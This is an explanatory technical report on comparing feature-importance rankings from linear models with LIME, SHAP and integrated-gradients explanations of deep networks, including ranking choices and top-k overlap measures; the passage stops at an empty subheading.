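# Agreement between feature-importance rankings from linear models and from explanations of deep networks

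## What is being compared, and why would anyone compare it?

Feature importance measures how much each input to a machine-learning model matters to the model's output. The inputs, or features, might be symptoms in a patient's record or words in a restaurant review. Sorting them by importance gives a ranking, and two models trained on the same data may give rankings that agree closely or hardly at all. This report covers comparisons between linear models, whose rankings can be read directly from the fitted model, and deep neural networks, whose rankings must be estimated by a separate procedure. People make these comparisons to test such procedures, to find out whether a network relies on different evidence from a simpler model, and to decide whether they need the network at all.

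### The score of a linear model

A linear model turns its inputs into a single number, the score. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the input values, the w's are the coefficients, and b is a constant that shifts the score. With two classes, the model predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Training finds values of w and b that fit the examples.

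Logistic regression, probably the most widely used linear classifier according to Müller, in *Linear Models for Classification*, treats the score as the log-odds of the positive class. If p is the probability of that class, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = score

Each coefficient in a logistic regression is the change in the log-odds when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and a coefficient of −0.7 roughly halves them. This proportional effect on the odds is the same for every case, whatever its other inputs are.

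A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same kind of score as logistic regression and predicts by the same rule, but it uses a different loss, the penalty for error that training tries to minimise. Write the true class y as +1 or −1. Logistic regression uses the log loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), which never reaches zero, so every training example influences the coefficients. The SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), which is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Only the remaining examples, called the support vectors, determine the coefficients. An SVM's score is not a log-odds, so its coefficients can't be interpreted directly in terms of probability, but their sizes can still be used to rank the inputs. Müller finds that the choice between the two models makes little difference in practice.

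### Why a deep network has no such list

A deep network also has weights, usually far more than a linear model, but no single weight gives an input's effect on the output the way a coefficient does. Each input feeds many hidden units, which feed further units, with a nonlinear function between layers. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The effect of changing one input then depends on which units are active, and that depends on all the other inputs.

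The problem appears even in a function with one input and one ReLU, such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is used in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The output equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 when x is above 1, so the coefficient of x is either 1 or 0, depending on the value of x.

The same thing happens in large networks. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto and colleagues (2020) proved that a deep ReLU network equals a finite set of linear models, each valid in its own region of the input space. Such a network therefore has many lists of coefficients, but no single list that holds everywhere. Even for a single input, the regional list is not the only one available. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a linear model from only the hidden units along chosen paths, and for the same input,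 one path can account for a positive prediction while another supports a negative one.

Some networks are exceptions because their designers build in coefficients, either one set shared by all cases or a separate set for each case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) catalogues such designs and cautions that, without explicit constraints, the values inside these networks may encode spurious correlations, so built-in coefficients are not guaranteed to be meaningful.

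### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

Researchers have to estimate feature importance in an ordinary deep network after training. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and three methods for producing one are very common.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single prediction by perturbing the input. For a review, it deletes random subsets of the words, runs the model on each altered copy and records the outputs. It then fits a small linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies and a limit of ten words in their experiments. The importance scores are the coefficients of this linear model, which only has to approximate the network near one input.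 If the network is strongly nonlinear even there, no linear model will approximate it accurately.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides up the output by a rule from cooperative game theory. Start from the base value, the output to expect when none of the inputs is known. Reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With M features, the value for feature i is

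φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The values add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value. Since the number of sets doubles with every extra feature, software usually approximates. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, does so with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula.

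Integrated gradients uses the gradient of the output instead of perturbing the inputs. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as the natural counterpart of a linear model's coefficients. Used alone, it can fail badly. In the one-ReLU function above, the slope at x = 2 is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. They therefore pick a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Multiplying this average by the input's change from the baseline gives its contribution. In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives x its full contribution of 1. The contributions always sum to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and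 at the baseline.

SHAP and integrated gradients give nearly the same result for a linear function. If the inputs are independent, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the input's distance from its average, while integrated gradients multiplies it by the distance from the baseline. On a nonlinear function, the two methods can differ even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the minimum of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path from the baseline. SHAP's approach of averaging over the orders in which the inputs are raised gives each input half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer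 over the other is somewhat subjective.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

All three methods explain one prediction at a time, so their importance scores are local. A linear model's coefficient is global because it applies to every case. Comparing them requires converting one to the level of the other before ranking the features.

Local values can be made global by summarising them over many cases. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by surface transport. For each trained model, they averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over 100 test shipments. Coefficients can also be made local by tying them to one case. For text, this can be as simple as keeping only the coefficients of words that occur in the document, as Lai, Cai and Tan (2019)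 did for their linear SVM in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*.

A feature can matter a great deal across a dataset and not at all for one case, or the reverse. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) warn, citing earlier work, that aggregating LIME's local weights does not reliably describe the whole model, but they consider SHAP values safe to aggregate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

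An explanation can seem convincing and still misrepresent how a model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

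Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

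*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that nobody can currently observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that depend on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Whether agreement with a linear model should be one of those proxies is a separate question.

### Two changes at once

The usual comparison is between a linear model's coefficients and a deep network's LIME or SHAP values. If the two rankings differ, either the change of model or the change in how importance is measured could be the reason.

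Lai and colleagues separated the model from the method of measuring importance by applying both a built-in and a post-hoc method to each model. The built-in importances are the coefficients for the linear SVM and the attention weights for the LSTM, a network that processes text word by word. Attention weights set how much each word counts when the network combines the words into a prediction. The table shows the ten most important words that each combination of model and method produced for one review of a burrito restaurant.

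| | Built-in importance | Post-hoc importance (LIME) |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model (SVM)** | sauce, seating, park, prepared, even, always, can, fresh, quick, favorite | the, dinner, be, quick, and, even, you, always, fresh, favorite |
| **Deep network (LSTM with attention)** | me, be, relatively, enough, always, fresh, ingredients, prepared, quick, favorite | dinner, ingredients, typically, fresh, places, cause, quick, and, favorite, always |

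The usual comparison, between the SVM's coefficients and LIME on the LSTM, changes both the model and the explanation method, and here the two lists share four words out of ten. When LIME is applied to both models, so that only the model changes, the lists share six. When the SVM's coefficients are compared with LIME on the same SVM, so that only the method changes, they share five. One review can't establish typical levels of agreement, but it shows why a low figure in the usual comparison is hard to interpret, since changing the method alone replaced half the words.

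Different kinds of study use different parts of this table. Tests of an explanation method use the top row, where the coefficients supply the right answer. Balfaqih and Arief did this as a preliminary check, running Kernel SHAP on logistic regression and finding a correlation of 1.000 between its output and the exact values from the closed formula. For their main comparison, they used the right-hand column and applied SHAP to every model, including the linear one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses a single cell at a time, comparing several post-hoc methods on one fixed model.

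The left-hand column, which compares coefficients with attention weights, is the least reliable, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on whether attention weights are faithful at all.

A diagonal comparison is much easier to interpret with a control in the top right cell. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), which has one, converted a logistic regression and a neural network into the same mathematical form and measured how each converted model's score responded to a unit change in one feature. For the logistic regression, the results matched the original coefficients almost perfectly after rescaling. The measuring procedure is therefore unlikely to explain any remaining differences for the neural network, which showed a similar relative pattern with larger differences in scale.

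### What people hope to learn

One reason for the comparison is to check an explanation method against a known answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten features. LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. This is a fairly easy test because LIME fits linear models, so a linear model should be the easiest for it to explain, although LIME did as well on decision trees. With a deep network, there is no known answer to check against. Using the coefficients of a separate linear model instead assumes that the two models rely on the same evidence, which may be false.

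People often compare rankings to learn whether a network relies on different features than a linear model does. In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, logistic regression and two small neural networks relied on the destination country and the type of product, while a deeper network relied on quantity, price, weight and value. The deeper network and logistic regression performed about equally well, with accuracies of 85.0% and 84.3%, but they would give a shipping manager quite different explanations of what drives the choice of transport.

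A deep learning model can, however, agree with linear models. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) reports SHAP shares for models that predict whether fragments of tumour protein will provoke an immune response. Gene identity accounted for between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total in the linear models, the SVM and the neural network, but far less in the tree-based models. Either the tree-based models missed a real signal or the others relied on a misleading one. The others also all fitted a separate coefficient for each gene, so the difference may partly reflect how they encoded the data.

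The third, practical reason is that a linear model may be enough if it finds the same features and predicts about as well. On restaurant reviews, Lai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.3% for the linear SVM and 95.5% for BERT, a large pretrained language network, a gap that some users would accept. On single sentences from a standard sentiment benchmark, the figures were 80.8% and 92.2%, and agreement about important words doesn't make up for a gap that large. Liu and Udell tested how stable rankings were when they repeatedly resampled the training data across 25 datasets. Logistic regression coefficients gave the most stable global rankings where models predicted well, but boosted trees with SHAP were more stable where models predicted poorly. Their experiment included no deep networks, so it only indirectly supports choosing a linear model over a deep one.

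*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that linear models are not always easier to interpret than deep networks, though interpretability is the usual reason given for preferring them. The training procedure for linear models is better understood, but nobody can hold thousands of coefficients in mind, and a compact network may be easier to follow than a linear model of that size. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and a coefficient on an obscure input explains little, whereas networks tend to work on raw features that people recognise.

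Coefficients also depend on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) therefore requires the weights to be much the same across independently drawn training sets before they are interpreted. Coefficients that fail this test still describe one fitted model exactly, but they are a poor standard for judging a network's ranking.

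## How does each model yield a ranked list?

Even when a linear model's coefficients are stable, ranking its features requires choosing what to sort by. Several choices are reasonable, and they can order the same fitted model's features differently. Ranking features by a network's post-hoc scores requires similar choices and a few extra ones. If the choices differ between the two models, the rankings can disagree for reasons unrelated to what either model learned.

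### Standardised coefficients

A coefficient is the change in a model's output per unit of input, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose a linear model of loan approval has coefficients of 0.00005 per dollar of income and 0.04 per year of age. Ranking the inputs by raw coefficient puts age first. Recording income in thousands of dollars would raise its coefficient to 0.05 and put income first, without changing any prediction.

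The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input, which measures how widely the input's values spread around their average. The result, called a standardised coefficient, is the change in the score when the input rises by one standard deviation, and it doesn't depend on the input's units. With standard deviations of 20,000 dollars for income and 15 years for age, the standardised coefficients are 1.0 and 0.6, so income ranks first.

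*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, an example in the documentation of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to the logarithm of wages from a 1985 survey. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, 0.117 in absolute value, compared with 0.055 for a year of education and 0.035 for a year of experience. But union membership is either 0 or 1, while experience ranges from 0 to 55 years. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation puts age, experience and education at the top of the ranking.

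Even after standardising, yes/no inputs are hard to compare with continuous ones. A feature present in half of all cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, so changing it from no to yes covers two standard deviations. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, therefore treat that change as comparable to a change of two standard deviations in a continuous input. They follow Gelman, who argued in 2008 that standardised coefficients overemphasise continuous features. Standardising and the two-standard-deviation rule give the same order when the yes/no feature is evenly split. But a feature present in 1% of cases has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so standardising gives it a fifth of the weight, relative to continuous inputs, that it has under the two-standard-deviation rule.

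### Coefficient size or average contribution?

A deep network's global ranking usually comes from mean absolute SHAP values, and it seems natural to compute the same quantity for the linear model. For independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give each of its SHAP values as

φ = w(x − mean of x)

The units cancel here, so there is no need to standardise the features. The resulting ranking can still differ from the ranking by coefficients. The difference is clearest in text, because some words are much rarer than others.

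Let x be 1 if a word occurs in a document and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of documents that contain it. The mean of x is then p. In a share p of the documents, the word's SHAP value has the absolute size |w|(1 − p), and in the remaining share 1 − p it has the size |w|p. The average is

p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = 2p(1 − p)|w|

A word with a coefficient of 3 that occurs in 1% of documents gets a score of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 3, or about 0.06. A word with a coefficient of 0.5 that occurs in half of documents gets 0.25. The common word now ranks first, although its coefficient is one-sixth as large and the model is the same.

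Whether the ranking flips depends on how the local values are averaged. *CIMLA* (2023), which presents a method for inferring causal networks, squares the SHAP values, averages the squares and takes the root. For a linear model with independent inputs, the result is the absolute coefficient times the standard deviation, which is again the standardised coefficient. For a word coded as present or absent, this equals |w|√(p(1 − p)), and the rare word ranks first again.

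| Sorting by | Rare word (1% of documents, coefficient 3) | Common word (50%, coefficient 0.5) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute coefficient | 3 | 0.5 | Rare |
| Root-mean-square SHAP value | 0.30 | 0.25 | Rare |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.06 | 0.25 | Common |
| SHAP value in a document that contains the word | 2.97 | 0.25 | Rare |

A linear model's raw coefficient measures a word's effect on the score when the word appears. The mean absolute SHAP value measures how much the word moves the score in an average document, and most documents don't contain it. Both are valid ways to rank words, but if raw coefficients from a linear model are compared with mean absolute SHAP values from a network, rare words will seem less important in the network even if it computes exactly the same function.

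A local SHAP list can include words that don't occur in the text, because the formula gives absent words a non-zero value too. In a document without the common word, for example, that word's value is −0.25. LIME avoids this problem because it only scores words it can delete. Dropping absent words from the SHAP list, as Lai and colleagues did with the SVM's coefficients, also avoids it.

### The penalty used in training

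Nearly all linear classifiers are trained with regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that makes the model less likely to fit noise. L1 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute coefficients to the loss, which sets many of them to exactly zero. L2 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients but rarely makes them zero.

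The choice between L1 and L2 penalties can reorder the features with little effect on accuracy. In *An Experiment on Feature Selection using Logistic Regression*, Islam, Mazumdar and Islam (2024) trained logistic regressions with each penalty to classify network traffic as normal or as one of ten kinds of attack, using 78 features. Accuracy was 95.7% with L1 and 96.9% with L2. Both rankings had the same top feature and shared seven of their top ten. However, the standard deviation of packet length ranked 19th under L1 and 2nd under L2, while the protocol ranked 18th under L1 and 45th under L2. Islam and colleagues don't mention rescaling the inputs when they describe their preprocessing, so differences in units may have affected both rankings.

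Units matter more when the model is trained with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. Without a penalty, dividing an input by its standard deviation before training gives the same result as multiplying its coefficient by the standard deviation afterwards. A penalty makes the two results differ, because an input measured on a small scale needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and that coefficient is penalized more. Larsson and Wallin fitted linear regressions with an L1 penalty to four real datasets, scaling the inputs either by their standard deviation or by their largest absolute value. On one dataset, the five largest coefficients under the first scaling were all zero under the second.

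They also work out what happens to yes/no features. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features and no noise, a feature with a true coefficient β above zero gets the estimate

β − λs / (n p(1 − p))

or zero if this is negative. Here λ is the strength of the L1 penalty, n is the number of cases, p is the share of cases with the feature and s is the number that the input is divided by before training. Take two features with the same true coefficient of 1, one present in half of the cases and the other in 1%, and let λ/n be 0.05. With no scaling (s = 1), the estimates are 0.8 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.9 and 0.5. Only dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), treats the two alike and gives 0.95 for both, and Larsson and Wallin show that this makes the estimates for rare features noisier. With an L2 penalty, dividing by the standard deviation is enough for equal treatment.

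This formula applies to linear regression, but penalties in logistic regression and linear SVMs also depend on coefficient size, so rare features are likely to lose rank there too. A rare word can therefore lose rank twice, first when the penalty shrinks its coefficient and again when someone averages its contribution over documents that don't contain it.

### Signs, and which output to explain

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention, in which the absolute value of a score gives the importance and the sign gives the direction. Some rankings keep the sign. In *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression on the words in abstracts to predict which research papers would be highly cited, and scored each word by e^w, the factor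 by which its presence multiplies the odds. A word with a coefficient of −2 scores 0.14, below the score of 1 for a word with no effect. This suits a search for words associated with high citation counts, but as a ranking of importance it puts some of the most influential words at the bottom, and its top-k list may have little in common with one based on absolute values.

Global SHAP rankings require taking absolute values before averaging. In a linear model, the SHAP value w(x − mean of x) averages to exactly zero over the data, whatever the coefficient w. A network's SHAP values also average to zero if the average covers the whole population that defines the expected outputs, because each SHAP value is a weighted sum of differences between expected outputs, and those expected outputs all have the same average.

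The ranking also depends on which model output is explained. For logistic regression, the formula w(x − mean of x) applies to the log-odds but not to the probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Lai and colleagues used a linear SVM that produced only a class, while LIME requires probabilities, so they gave LIME 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other. Deleting a word then had an effect only if it helped to change the predicted class, so LIME was explaining a step function rather than the SVM's linear score. This may partly explain why LIME and the SVM's coefficients differed on the burrito review.

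### From many cases to one ranking

Most global importance scores are averages of scores for individual cases, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out, but they don't all average the same thing. Mean absolute SHAP values measure how far a feature moves the output. SAGE, another method based on Shapley values, averages each feature's effect on the loss, so a feature scores higher if it makes predictions more accurate. A feature that moves the output a lot, but often in the wrong direction, can rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

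In *CoxSE*, Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024) compared a linear survival model with a deep one explained by SHAP, averaging the absolute local values for both. Using the same rule removes one possible source of disagreement, but the local values must also measure the same thing for the rankings to be comparable.

Another option is to average ranks. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, for networks that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They ranked the features separately for each patient, averaged each feature's ranks over all patients and sorted the features by average rank.

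Averaging scores and averaging ranks can put features in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten patients and two features. Feature A has an importance of 9 for one patient and 0.1 for the other nine, and feature B has 0.5 for everyone. Averaging scores puts A first, with 0.99 against 0.5 for B, but averaging ranks puts B first, with 1.1 against 1.9 for A. Averaging scores lets a few extreme cases dominate, which may be desirable if those are the patients that matter most. Averaging ranks weights every patient equally but ignores the size of the gap between two features.

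The result also depends on which cases are averaged. For the rare word in the table above, averaging only over documents that contain it would give 2.97 instead of 0.06.

### Features made of several columns

A category such as occupation has no natural numeric value, so linear models and many networks receive it as a set of yes/no columns, one for each value (one-hot encoding). *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) notes that one can rank the columns separately or add up their weights for a category total.

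Summing over the columns of a categorical feature works for local contributions but not for signed coefficients. In scikit-learn's wage model, the six occupation columns include coefficients of 0.091 for management, 0.072 for professional work and −0.091 for service work. All six sum to about −0.0003, which would make occupation look irrelevant. Summing one worker's SHAP values over the same columns gives the coefficient of that worker's occupation minus the average coefficient across the workforce. Averaging the absolute values of these totals over workers then gives an importance score for occupation.

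Leaving the columns separate can fill a top-k list with duplicates. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with one column for being a smoker and another for not being one. An explanation may list both as important reasons for a low cancer risk, though they record the same fact. A linear model with an L2 penalty would give the two columns coefficients of opposite sign, each half the size that a single column would get.

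Sorting continuous inputs into ranges raises a similar problem. Hwang and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, retraining the model each time they changed how age was recorded. Using five or ten age ranges instead of exact ages moved age by as many as 20 places in some individuals' SHAP rankings. Even without retraining, replacing one person's exact age with the median of one of 12 ranges lowered age from first place to fifth in the explanation.

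The size of the effect may be different for linear models and deep networks, which were not tested. Still, researchers often give a linear model age ranges so that it can fit a curve, and give a network the exact age. The two rankings then cover different features, and the age-range columns have to be combined before the rankings can be compared.

### Zeros and ties

With LIME or L1 regularisation, most importance scores in a ranking can be exactly zero. If only six features have non-zero scores, software will often fill the other four places in a top-10 list alphabetically or by position in the dataset. When both lists are filled this way, they may share features that neither model uses, which inflates the agreement. Stopping each list at the last non-zero score avoids this, but the two lists may then have different lengths. Another option is to break the ties at random many times and average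 the results. Measures that compare whole rankings need their own rules for ties.

### Matching word pieces to words

A linear text model usually has one coefficient per word. BERT and similar networks split words into smaller pieces called tokens, and some explanation methods score each token. LIME can score whole words by deleting them, but attention weights and gradient-based scores have to be converted from token scores to word scores.

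Lai and colleagues did the conversion by character position. They recorded where each word and each token begins and ends, and gave every word the weights of the tokens that overlap it. If a token lies only partly inside a word, the word gets a proportional share:

word's importance = Σ (share of the token's characters inside the word) × (token's importance)

In one example, a tokeniser splits the word "good" in "It's a good day." into "go" and "od". Both pieces lie entirely inside the word, so their weights are added. In another example, a word covers characters 2 to 5, one token covers characters 2 to 3 and another covers 4 to 6. The word gets all of the first token's weight and two thirds of the second's.

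Adding the scores of a word's pieces favours words split into many pieces. If "go" has a weight of 0.06, "od" has 0.04 and "day" has 0.08, adding puts "good" first with 0.10, while averaging gives it 0.05 and puts "day" first. Attention weights are never negative, but SHAP values and integrated gradients can be, so the scores of a word's pieces can cancel out when added. Adding before taking the absolute value gives the size of the word's net effect, while taking absolute values first gives the combined size of its pieces' scores.

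The ranking also needs a rule for words that occur more than once. For their LSTM, Lai and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all occurrences of a word. In a linear model that counts words, a word's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its number of occurrences.

Finally, some items appear in only one of the lists. BERT adds special markers that aren't words, and it accepts only a limited length of text. Lai and colleagues set the limit at 300 tokens for hotel reviews, which averaged 164 words. Words beyond the limit can't affect BERT's prediction, but they can still appear in the linear model's list.

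### What a comparison should state

Readers can't reproduce or interpret an agreement figure without knowing at least the following:

- how the inputs were scaled before training, and the type and strength of the linear model's penalty
- whether the linear ranking uses raw coefficients, standardised coefficients or contributions, and whether it ignores signs
- which output the explanation method was applied to, and what it treated as the baseline or average input
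- which cases went into a global ranking, and whether the scores or the ranks were averaged
- how columns, tokens and repeated words were combined into one shared list of features
- what happened to zeros and ties

It also helps to compare two defensible rankings of the linear model's features, such as those by mean absolute and by root-mean-square SHAP value. If these rankings share only seven of their top ten features, an overlap of seven with the network's top ten is no evidence that the network relies on different features.

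## How is overlap measured as the list grows longer?

Most people who use a feature ranking look only at the top of it. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanation methods, and 21 said the set of top features was the most critical information. They typically looked at the top 5 to 10. A simple way to compare two rankings is therefore to cut both off at the same length and count the features they share.

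### Overlap at k and Jaccard similarity

A top-k list contains the k features with the largest absolute importance. If two top-k lists share r features, their overlap at k is

o = r / k

Krishna and colleagues call this quantity feature agreement. Jaccard similarity divides r by the number of distinct features in the two lists together. Two lists of k features that share r of them contain 2k − r distinct features, so

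J = r / (2k − r) = o / (2 − o)

Overlap o can be calculated from Jaccard similarity J as o = 2J / (1 + J). Two lists that share half their features have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The two measures are equal at 0 and 1, and Jaccard similarity is lower everywhere in between.

Some papers use "overlap" to mean Jaccard similarity. In *Brain Age Prediction With Morphological Features Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lombardi, Monaco and colleagues (2021) compared a deep network with an L1-penalized linear model and found an overlap of around 70% between the models' top 10 features. They calculated overlap with the Jaccard formula, so the two lists probably shared eight features, which would give 0.67, rather than seven, which would give 0.54.

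For a fixed k, overlap and Jaccard similarity always rank pairs of lists in the same order, but their averages may not. Suppose the two lists match completely for one case and share nothing for another. The average overlap and the average Jaccard similarity are then both 0.5. If the lists instead share half their features in both cases, the average overlap is still 0.5, but the average Jaccard similarity is 0.33. The formula for converting between the measures works for a single pair of lists but can give the wrong answer when applied to an average.

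Neither measure takes account of the order of features within the lists or the direction of their effects.

### The overlap curve

An overlap curve plots overlap at k against k. These curves became established in genomics, where *Multiple Lab Comparison of Microarray Platforms* (Irizarry, Warren and colleagues, 2004) introduced them as "correspondence at the top" plots. Ten laboratories used three types of microarray, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to compare the same two RNA samples. The samples differed in only a few genes. For about 95% of genes, the measured differences seemed to be mostly noise, so a correlation across all genes would have been low even between laboratories that agreed about the few genes that mattered. Irizarry and colleagues therefore ranked the genes by the size of the measured difference and plotted the proportion shared by lists of 25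 to 100 genes. *Nature Methods* published the study in 2005 as *Multiple-laboratory comparison of microarray platforms*. Geneticists still use these plots, for example in *Benchmarking cell-type-specific spatially variable gene detection methods*, which covers every list length from 1 to 200.

Feature rankings have the same problem when most features barely affect the output, because the order of those features is then largely noise.

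A small example shows how a curve behaves. Suppose there are 20 features, and the two models rank these ten highest:

- linear model: A B C D E F G H I J
- deep network: C A K B E L D M F N

At k = 1, one list contains only A and the other only C, so they share nothing. They share A at k = 2, and A, B, C and E by k = 5. The network's next five features include L, M and N, which the linear model ranks outside its top ten. From k = 1 to 10, the lists share 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 features. Overlap, the shared count divided by k, therefore rises from 0 at k = 1 to 0.80 at k = 5 and falls to 0.60 by k = 10.

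The curve must eventually rise again, reaching 1 when k equals the total number of features, d (20 in this example), because both lists then contain every feature. Once k is more than half of d, the lists must share at least 2k − d features. At k = 15, for example, each list leaves out only five features, so the two must share at least ten, an overlap of at least 0.67. Even a ranking and its exact reverse, which share no features up to k = 10, have an overlap of 0.89 at k = 18.

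### How much would random lists overlap?

If the network's top-k list were k features chosen at random from all d, each would have a k/d chance of also being in the linear model's list. The expected number of shared features would then be k²/d, and the expected overlap, or chance level, would be k/d. On the plot, the chance level is a straight line that reaches 1 when k = d. It is 0.001 for ten features out of 10,000 and 0.5 for ten out of 20.

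The probability that random lists share exactly r features comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

P(r) = C(k, r) × C(d − k, k − r) / C(d, k)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The numerator is the number of lists with r features from the linear model's top k and k − r from the other features. The denominator is the number of possible lists of length k. Adding up P(r) through P(k) gives the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one. In the example, 75 of the 15,504 possible five-feature lists share exactly four features with the linear model's top five and one shares all five, so the probability of four or more is 76/15,504, or about 0.005.

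Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index that subtracts the expected overlap and rescales the result:

corrected index = (o − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. On the plot, it is the height of the overlap curve above the chance line, divided by the distance from the chance line to 1. Kuncheva designed it to compare repeated runs of one feature-selection procedure, but the formula applies to any two lists of equal length. To show why a correction for chance was necessary, Kuncheva generated ten random rankings and compared them at every list length k. Their average Jaccard similarity rose with k, while the corrected index stayed around zero.

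The table gives all these measures for the example.

| k | Shared features | Overlap | Jaccard similarity | Chance level | Corrected index | Probability of sharing at least as many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.013 |
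| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Overlap is 0.67 at k = 3, 6 and 9, but the corrected index falls from 0.61 to 0.52 to 0.39 because the overlap expected by chance rises with k. At k = 10 the lists share six features, but two random lists of that length would share at least six a third of the time.

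The corrected index is undefined at k = d, where the formula divides zero by zero. Its lowest possible value depends on k. It can reach −1 only when k is exactly half of d, and two short lists that share nothing score just below zero. The −0.05 at k = 1 is therefore the lowest possible value for that list length.

The index and the probability also measure different things. The index measures how strong the agreement is, while the probability is the chance of getting that much agreement by luck, which depends heavily on the length of the lists. *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists, Hypergeometric Distribution, and Stringency* compares rankings of 22,283 genes from three disease studies and finds that the overlap can become extremely significant when the lists are long. Even weak agreement can be enough. Two random lists of 5,000 of these genes would have an average overlap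 of 0.22. An actual overlap of 0.25 would give a corrected index of only 0.03, but the probability of doing that well by chance is less than one in a million.

#### Which features count towards d?

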